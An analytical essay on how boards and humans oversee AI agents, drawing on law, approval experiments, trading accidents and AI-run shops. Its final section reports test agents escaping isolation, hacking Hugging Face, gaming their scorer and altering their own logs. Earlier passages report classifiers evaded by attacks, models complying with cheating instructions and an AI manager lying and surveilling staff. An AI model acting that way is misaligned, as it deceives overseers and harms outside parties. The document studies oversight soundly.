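The small number of fines could mean that managers are more careful, or that cases are too hard to prove. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed simplifying the regime to halve its administrative burden. They planned to keep a named person answerable for each area.

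That principle would suit AI agents better than a general requirement for a human director. A bank could make one executive responsible for its lending agents, with a written duty to test them and the authority to stop them. But an executive who could neither understand the agents nor stop them in practice would oversee them in name only, like a nominee director.

### Directors who rely on AI agents

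No court has yet decided how these duties apply to a board that hands its company's operations to AI agents. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence (2026)* argues that choosing to use AI is part of the board's job, so existing duties cover it. The article describes the broad duty to act in the company's best interests as flexible enough to cover that choice, but notes that it is rarely enforced.

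Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on information from the company's officers and employees, or from any other "person" whom the company has chosen with reasonable care for their expertise. Mojica's *AI In The C-Suite* points out that an AI system is none of these. It is unclear whether the law protects directors who rely on a human expert who relied on AI.

Irvin and colleagues, who are lawyers in private practice, think that an AI system nobody can explain could expose directors to both kinds of oversight claim. A court might decide that a board has no real reporting system if nobody in the company understands its main operations. As the risks of such systems become better known, directors will also find it harder to say they had no warning. The lawyers propose adding AI-generated information to the list of things a director may rely on when claiming legal costs back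 from the company. They say this is not meant to remove the duty of oversight. It also wouldn't make the information more accurate, so it would mainly change who pays when something goes wrong.

Mojica worries that the Delaware test is too easy to satisfy. Suppose Caremark's board had used an AI monitor that caught only 40% of illegal payments. The directors might escape liability because they had set up a system, even though it missed most of the payments. A weak monitor could still be useful against repeated offences. If it had an independent 40% chance of catching each of five payments, it would catch at least one 92% of the time. But if it couldn't recognise a particular type of payment, it might miss all five, and its monthly reports to the board would show no problems.

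Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wants the law to be stricter. Strine (2025) argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that a company's ignorance of how its AI works should be "the exact opposite of a defense" when the AI harms someone. Managers would have to know how the system typically behaves in its intended uses, but they would not have to explain every output. At least at first, companies would pay for the harm even if they had not been careless. Strine also wants directors to see the systems in use. The directors of a bank that approves loans with AI, for example, should look at the process as both a loan officer and a customer would.

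Other writers expect human supervision to become less important. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, suggests that owners could delegate even the general monitoring of a business to machines, and that in some fields it may become efficient to have no human oversight. Directors' duties would then matter less, because people would make fewer decisions. It would also be easy to argue that directors fulfil their duty by leaving a system alone once it outperforms people.

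The argument is strongest for individual decisions. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are wrong. A human reviewer corrects five of them but also wrongly overrules 2% of the 990 good decisions, adding about 20 new errors. The company ends up with about 25 errors instead of 10, and it has also paid for the review. In this case, a director who insisted on checking every decision would leave the company worse off.

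This doesn't hold if some errors do far more damage than others. One of the five that the reviewer corrected might have bankrupted the company, while the 20 new ones might each cost a few dollars. Someone also has to establish that the system outperforms people, and check again whenever the market or the software changes. Leeson appeared to outperform everyone too, and the court criticised his superiors for never having his results independently assessed.

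The rule in *Re Barings* allows a good deal of automation, because directors may trust the people they delegate to, and how much supervision they must provide depends on the facts. A court might well accept independent tests, spending limits and a review of unusual cases in place of a human check on every decision. It would be much harder to defend a director who had never asked how the system was tested or who could stop it.

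These duties have no effect if a company has no directors. Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, expected the first fully automated companies to be subsidiaries with narrow tasks, in places where the law doesn't require human directors. The parent's directors would still answer to its shareholders for the decision to automate the subsidiary. But the subsidiary's victims would have no human within it to hold responsible, which could make the arrangement attractive to a parent that wanted to avoid liability.

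Armour and Eidenmüller observe that a requirement for human directors would then serve mainly to ensure that people oversee such companies. The experience of Sark and Singapore suggests that the requirement could easily fail to ensure this. Armour and Eidenmüller also discuss alternatives that don't depend on a director's diligence. Regulators could examine the controlling software before the company starts work, or the law could make the company pay for any unlawful harm the software causes and require it to carry insurance. An insurer liable for the damage would have a reason to inspect the software, and unlike a nominee paid S$50 a year, it could refuse cover until the company fixed any problems it found.

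## Experiments on supervisors and on blame

Lawmakers who require a human director or reviewer assume that this person will notice when something is wrong and stop it. In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. The research available at the time suggested that people could not do what these policies asked of them. Green also argued that the policies did harm, because they made faulty algorithms look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites Green for the point that human oversight often becomes a procedure with little substance.

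Much of that evidence came from studies of software that gives advice, such as a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Newer studies also cover AI agents that ask permission to act. In some of these studies, researchers plant errors in the work and count how many the reviewers catch.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for approval.

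A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one request in 100 were dangerous, a user who read everything and never made a mistake would still approve 99%. But other evidence suggests that many people don't read the requests. About 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point turned the requests off or told the program to stop asking about commands. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people who used AI agents read the requests carefully, and 13 clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

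People who are careful about one part of an agent's work may neglect another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. An action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions unread more often than the others, perhaps because they used agents more. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action.

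Unread approvals cause damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, and some reports involved both problems.

Sometimes no person looks at the result either. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where developers share and review software. Most changes written by AI received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviews.

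Users who stop approving each step may still supervise an agent by interrupting it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users did this more often than new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Supervising this way can work well as long as the agent is slow enough to interrupt.

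### How often people catch a planted error

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A classifier, an AI model that checks each command and blocks risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

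A human reviewer would have added little to the classifier, which missed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default on most subscription plans, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. The company's data from real use also favor the classifier, but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had chosen which mode to work in, and an AI model graded the harm.

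Reviewers' decisions depend heavily on what they see. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent asks to send the auditor a file. This looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent copied the raw invoices into that file. Four groups of 20 volunteers saw different amounts of evidence.

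| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log in order of time | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised to show what the action would result in | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

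Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from organising that information could be due to chance. Even the best-equipped group approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions, although half the actions they reviewed were forbidden, which should have kept them alert. At 33 seconds a decision, the 600 decisions an hour in the earlier example would take between five and six people working full time.

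If reviewing each action takes too long, supervisors can try to decide more in advance, as Baum and colleagues recommend. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a simple version of this. 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge.

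One group decided on every action, and 40% of the excessive ones went ahead. A second group decided only on actions that an AI model passed on to them. These included all seven excessive actions, of which 46% went ahead. A third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and 60% of the excessive actions went ahead.

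The rules failed mainly because they postponed the decision. People set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and when the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. They may have wanted some of these, such as a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight. Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because Yan put all the late recruits in the group that wrote rules. Still, people in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a supervisor's sense of control is poor evidence that oversight works.

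### Experts, time pressure and explanations

Experts make this kind of mistake too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

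Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. The effect was smaller in an experiment that used a working AI system instead of planted errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. The advice generally improved their estimates. The researchers measured an automation bias rate of 7%, counting cases where wrong advice overturned an estimate the expert had got right alone. A time limit didn't make these cases more common, but it made experts rely more on the AI and made the resulting errors larger.

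Asking the AI to explain itself does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review. The same review found that people defer more when a recommendation is harder to check. Developers take similar shortcuts, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

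AI assistance may also help supervisors least when the AI is wrong, which is when they most need help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence and people made the final decision. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

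### Designs that improved review

People do review better with some kinds of help. When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, a court can issue a default judgment, but someone should first check that the claimant's papers meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for this work. Reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance on the debt, which is one of the requirements.

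That assistant helped people answer specific questions and pointed them to the relevant documents. Similarly, the most effective display that Hossain and colleagues tested linked each statement to recorded events that the reviewer could open. The records came from separate software, not from the agent's own account. Both designs made checking easier, whereas a fluent explanation mainly makes an answer more convincing.

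An automatic block can do more than a better display. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that traced each file's origin and stopped forbidden actions without asking anyone. For one agent, it cut the rate of harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. Anthropic's classifier missed 12% of the attacks that the evaluator Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. People overseeing such systems mostly decide what to block and find out how often the block fails. A board could never approve each action, but it might realistically do this work or hire someone to do it.

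### Does having something to lose make people check?

Overseers also need a reason to act, and money is the easiest one for researchers to provide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered questions about small details in films and could always decline. The AI advice was nearly always wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the time, and those who could consult it declined 6% of the time.

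In a later experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among those with the AI, this raised the share of questions they declined from 2% to 8% and the share they got right from 11% to 16%. They also asked for its advice less often. But people with neither the AI nor the money got 28% right, so taking away the bad advice helped much more than paying for accuracy. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) even found that people followed wrong AI advice more when the stakes were higher, though this was only a trend.

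In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people showed less automation bias when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. They overlooked fewer problems that the system had failed to flag and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. But two years earlier, the same researchers and a colleague had found that this kind of accountability had no significant effect on professional pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more and made fewer errors, but that could be because careful pilots also feel responsible.

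Making directors accountable might therefore help, especially if, like the nominees in Singapore, they have never felt responsible for their company. The effect should also depend on what they have to justify. The students and other volunteers in these experiments checked more when they had to answer for being right. That standard is harder to satisfy with paperwork than Delaware's duty of oversight.

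### Where the blame goes

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people can avoid punishment by letting someone else make an unfair decision. They put students in groups of four: a decider, a possible delegate and two recipients. Each group had 20 points to share, with each point worth about $2.40. The fair split gave everyone 5 points, while the unfair one gave the decider and the delegate 9 each and the recipients 1 each. The decider could choose a split or hand the choice to the delegate, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one recipient could give up a point to take away up to 7 points from the others.

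In another version, the decider could hand the choice to a die instead of a person. The table shows the average number of points recipients took away after an unfair split.

| Who chose the unfair split | Taken from the decider | Taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| The decider | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The delegate | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person therefore spared the decider most of the punishment, and it was also the most profitable choice. Delegates chose the unfair split 40% of the time, so a decider who delegated could expect 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24), or about 5.9 points. Choosing the unfair split directly earned 4.7 points on average, and choosing the fair one 4.8. Only 17% of deciders delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when the recipients could.

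When recipients could punish, the unfair split was about as common when delegation was impossible (38% of groups) as when it was allowed (39%). The samples were small, with 32 and 36 groups, but the experiment is a clear laboratory example of blame shifting. The pattern persisted when students played ten rounds. Recipients kept sparing the deciders, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

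Blaming a die reduced the decider's punishment by about a third, while blaming a person reduced it by more than two-thirds. If the public sees an AI agent as more like a die than a person, a company that wants to avoid blame should put a human supervisor between itself and the agent.

The delegate in this experiment had a real choice, though, and gained from being unfair. A supervisor who approves hundreds of actions an hour may neither deserve the blame nor have power over the outcome. People might blame such a supervisor less if they knew this. But *Shifting Blame?* (Garofalo and Rott) reports an experiment in which recipients punished both the person who had made an unfair decision and a spokesperson who only announced it, so being powerless evidently doesn't protect someone completely.

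### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the system and the company behind it. In 2019 the anthropologist M. C. Elish called this person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to absorb the impact and protect the people inside.

Elish based the idea on accidents, not experiments. One was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light in the control room went out when a valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Another was the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot switched off over the Atlantic and left the pilots to fly by hand. Much of the blame fell on the people at the controls. These cases show how a system's design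 can lead people to make mistakes, but not how often people are blamed for the design's faults. The operators and pilots also made serious mistakes of their own.

Awad and colleagues tested a related question in 2020, using stories about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. If only one of them had made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. If both had, people blamed the machine less. Blame therefore depended on who had made a mistake, whereas a simple version of Elish's idea would predict that people blame the human regardless of the facts. When a supervisor approves an agent's dangerous command, as 86% of Anthropic's testers did, both have made a mistake, and that is the case in which people blamed the machine less.

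### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegation can also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people report ten die rolls and paid them a cent for each point, so they could earn more by lying. In the first experiment, with 597 people, some reported the rolls themselves and others had a program do it, which they instructed in different ways.

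| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the program what number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Picked example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The less precisely people had to say what they wanted, the more they cheated. With the dial, they could ask for profit without having to tell the program to lie. A board is in a similar position if it gives its AI agents a profit target and never asks how they meet it, though it could do the same with human managers. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language for the die-roll task, they showed no clear tendency to request more cheating from machines than from humans.

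The larger difference was in how often people and AI models obeyed. When told to cheat fully, people complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. AI models complied about 60% to 95% of the time, depending on the task. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Strictly forbidding the particular form of cheating reduced compliance. When an AI agent obeys an instruction to cheat, its owner loses the protection of a subordinate who refuses, as a subsidiary's directors sometimes must.

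### What short tasks can tell us about boards

None of these experiments tested a board of directors. Participants mostly worked alone for less than an hour, for little or no money, on behalf of people they would never meet. Directors have colleagues, advisers and weeks to think, and their reputations are a larger stake than 10 cents a question. They also rarely approve single commands. They approve something closer to the plans that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the time, a rate that suggests people still push back when asked about a whole task.

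Other differences make a board's work harder. A developer can read the command on the screen, while directors usually get someone else's summary. Researchers also plant frequent errors in their experiments because they can't wait years for a real one. If attention drops within a session of 50 requests, it probably won't last through years of reports that show no problems.

The blame experiments are probably a better guide to the public's first reaction than to a court's judgment. Bartling and Fischbacher's recipients knew who had chosen the split and had no other facts to consider. A court can demand documents, question witnesses and look beyond the person closest to the loss, as the British court did in the Barings case. But companies also care about the first reaction, because an executive can lose a job over it long before any trial.

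Experiments are better at showing what improves review, such as clearer evidence or fewer requests, than at predicting how often a particular board will fail. A company can measure how often its own supervisors miss errors by planting harmless ones in the work they review and counting how many they catch. The same test would work on a board if its members agreed in advance to let someone put a false figure in the reports they receive.

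## The record of fast automated operations

Experiments can measure how often supervisors miss a planted error, but not how long a real error runs or how much damage it does. Some real cases come from share trading, where regulators have reconstructed accidents minute by minute. Others come from AI agents, which have run a few small shops since 2025. In 2026, agents being tested at several AI companies broke into outside systems.

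### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a limit

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs made unintended trades for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

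The program was a router that split each order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, but left its code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. Orders of the new type that reached the eighth server therefore started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

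Knight had a warning before trading opened. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

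Senior staff saw at the opening that large positions were building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large positions came from.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers as well.

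Knight's staff noticed the positions almost at once, and they had a strong reason to act because the firm was losing its own money. They failed the other two conditions because they couldn't judge what they saw and one of their own orders made the problem worse.

An automatic limit would have helped Knight more than faster reactions from staff. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, and the firm eventually lost about 7% of their value. At those rates, a supervisor who disconnected the router after five minutes would have left Knight with about $740 million of positions and a loss of about $50 million. An automatic $20 million cap on positions would have stopped the router in about eight seconds and limited the loss to about $1.4 million. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

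Knight's leaders had formally approved its controls. A rule adopted in 2010 required the chief executive to certify every year that the controls were adequate. In March 2012 he signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and he didn't notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him. All of them believed that Knight complied, but the reviews they relied on had never covered a possible router malfunction. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and it had fixed only the system involved.

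### Citigroup: what stopped a $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

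The trader checked the size of the order in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down and the program had replaced the price with minus one, so the field showed minus 58 million. That looked right to someone expecting to sell $58 million of shares.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The rest were soft, and the trader overrode all of them with one click. A final box showed the remaining order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

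| What happened to the order | Value | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled before it reached the trading algorithm | $248 billion | Hard blocks on the size of individual orders |
| Rejected by the trading system | $7 billion | Missing data and markets closed for the holiday |
| Suspended after selling had begun | $163 billion | Automatic checks, such as one on the rate of orders |
| Cancelled at 9:10 | $24.6 billion | The trader |
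| Sold | $1.4 billion | Nothing |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order. The algorithm was also meant to sell the shares in small slices over the whole day, so it sold relatively little in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The people responsible for monitoring did much worse. The team that normally monitored these orders had staff on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48, six minutes before the mistake. That desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none of them. While prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the news to find out what was moving the market. A third team used software that filtered out nearly all the alerts. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled,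 got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake by looking at a separate risk system. The system should have shown that the bank stood to gain from rising prices on about $1.1 billion of shares, but it showed a large and growing bet on falling prices. Independent information exposed the error, as the calls to Asia had at Allfirst. The monitoring desk also had its information in time, but didn't connect the alerts with the falling market.

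One more limit, a hard block on the total value of a basket, would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had this block since 2013, but nobody had installed it in London, and in nine years the parent company had not made sure that its subsidiary used it.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes repeated criticism of the subsidiary's trading controls from 2018 onwards, both from the regulator and from Citigroup's own risk and compliance staff. In June 2018, internal auditors tested 19 controls in the part of the business where the trader worked, and only three were automated. Citigroup did fix most of the problems its auditors and compliance staff identified during those years. The two regulators fined the subsidiary a total of about £61.6 million.

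The Citigroup case also shows the risk of relying too much on automatic limits, which someone has to keep up to date. One control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by more than a set percentage. Staff raised the percentage from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. On the day of the mistake, the control suspended only eight orders.

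A hard limit also catches only errors large enough to cross it. Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup introduced a $4 billion limit on baskets in London. If a trader typed one zero too many and tried to sell $580 million of shares instead of $58 million, the order would be well under that limit, and someone would have to notice the soft warning to stop it.

### Project Vend: an AI supervisor for an AI shopkeeper

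The trading programs at Knight and Citigroup followed fixed rules, whereas an AI agent also has to decide what to do. Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs tested such an agent on a small scale by having Claudius, based on Anthropic's Claude models, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, in 2025, Claudius lost money. Staff persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

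Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better software and branches in New York and London. Money-losing weeks became rare. Claudius also began reporting to an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve all financial decisions.

Under Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive that supervised Claudius, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of an item, whereas a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour Cash's supervision.

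The main reason appears to be that both agents ran on the same model and were too eager to please. When an employee proposed fixing the price of January's onions months ahead, neither agent objected, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence" instead of the business. The onion contract is a small real example of what Reid and colleagues had warned about, that one AI may miss another's errors if they share the same flaws.

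The experiment can't show how much difference the chief executive made, because Anthropic also changed the models, software and instructions. The staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic attributes more of the improvement to procedures than to the chief executive. For example, Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before replying to a customer. Anthropic also didn't let Claudius pay for anything itself, so every purchase still needed a human.

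Seymour Cash's authority was easy to undermine. After a disputed vote on what to call the chief executive, Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir had won the job, and the humans running the experiment had to step in. When Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop, the reporters presented a forged record of a board vote suspending the chief executive's powers. Seymour Cash accepted it, and the shop gave its goods away. An AI supervisor needs a reliable way to check who is entitled to give it orders, much as the staff in Dongguan had to decide whose instructions counted.

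AI supervision can still work. Anthropic's classifier for coding agents did far better than the human testers. It answered a single question and could block a command without discussing it with the agent, whereas Seymour Cash had to make business judgments while talking to a subordinate that kept asking for exceptions.

The humans around Claudius could meet all four conditions, at least for the mistakes they noticed. The shop was small and slow, its messages were on the staff's own chat system, and someone could cancel a bad deal before any money moved. But some of the most useful corrections came from employees who happened to be reading the chat, which a larger business could not count on.

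### Andon Market: a shop with an AI manager

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that sells games, tote bags and household items. An AI agent called Luna manages it. The founders gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna chooses the products, sets the prices and hires the staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves.

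Luna soon made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes one of these orders. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, also reports that Luna made false statements, surveilled employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Luna had predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. According to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, the shop was still losing money in September, though its employees were satisfied.

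Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs runs its shops and cafés with no human "decision-makers". Each has a lead agent that works like a chief executive, with other agents under it for tasks such as purchasing. But humans still make some important decisions. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in August Luna, the store's AI boss, recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

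Human review suits dismissals, because they are rare, take days and seriously affect someone. The reviewers could judge the record of shifts for themselves. But the review could not have caught Luna's earlier failure to act. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a policy on lateness and then forgotten it. Supervisors who see only the actions an agent proposes won't learn what it has neglected, so they would have to check the time sheets themselves.

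The small budget also protects the owners. If Luna can spend only the $100,000 it was given, bad purchases can't cost them more than that, however poor its judgment or theirs, though the lease and any legal claims could cost extra. Andon Market is therefore evidence that people can supervise a slow business with limited funds, but it provides little evidence about a fast one.

### OpenAI: three weeks between an alert and a shutdown

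The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is a much more serious case. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. The tests were supposed to be isolated from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some of the tasks may have been impossible.

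The agents found a way onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They could already produce the answers to the test without solving it properly. Most were trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

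OpenAI's own staff were responsible for watching the tests and had several chances to stop them. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff at OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents that were using the board to move through the network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
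| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of a shared software store | Staff took the store offline and closed some gaps, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

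Speed was only part of the problem. The agents did most of the damage at Hugging Face in about three days, but OpenAI had already been investigating their behaviour for two weeks. Its staff received the warnings and had the power to stop the tests, but they misjudged what they were seeing. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't understand the importance of the message board. Staff responded to each warning by repairing or assessing one problem, much as Knight had fixed only the system behind its previous loss.

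Outside information was again decisive. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The connection became clear when OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the passwords and keys and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in.

OpenAI succeeded in switching the agents off, but not all at once. It stopped the hacking tests on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. Six days later it found another version still running. On 19 July, agents based on a different model had also regained access to OpenAI's systems with keys that earlier agents had left behind. To stop its agents, a company therefore needs both an off switch and a complete list of where they run and what they can still reach.

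OpenAI already used an automatic reviewer to check what agents do in its public products, but it hadn't applied the reviewer to the research tests. When it later ran the reviewer on records from the incident, the software flagged many of the dangerous actions. Because this test was done in hindsight on selected cases, it doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised or whether anyone would have acted on its warnings. Still, Knight, Citigroup and OpenAI each had a relevant control in one part of the business but not where the failure occurred.

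The case also weakens the argument that AI agents are easy to oversee because a company can log everything they do. The agents put a lot of effort into altering the records of their own actions. They seem to have been trying mainly to fool the automatic scorer, but the altered records could have fooled a human reader too. OpenAI could still read much of the agents' written reasoning, including explicit plans to deceive the scorer.

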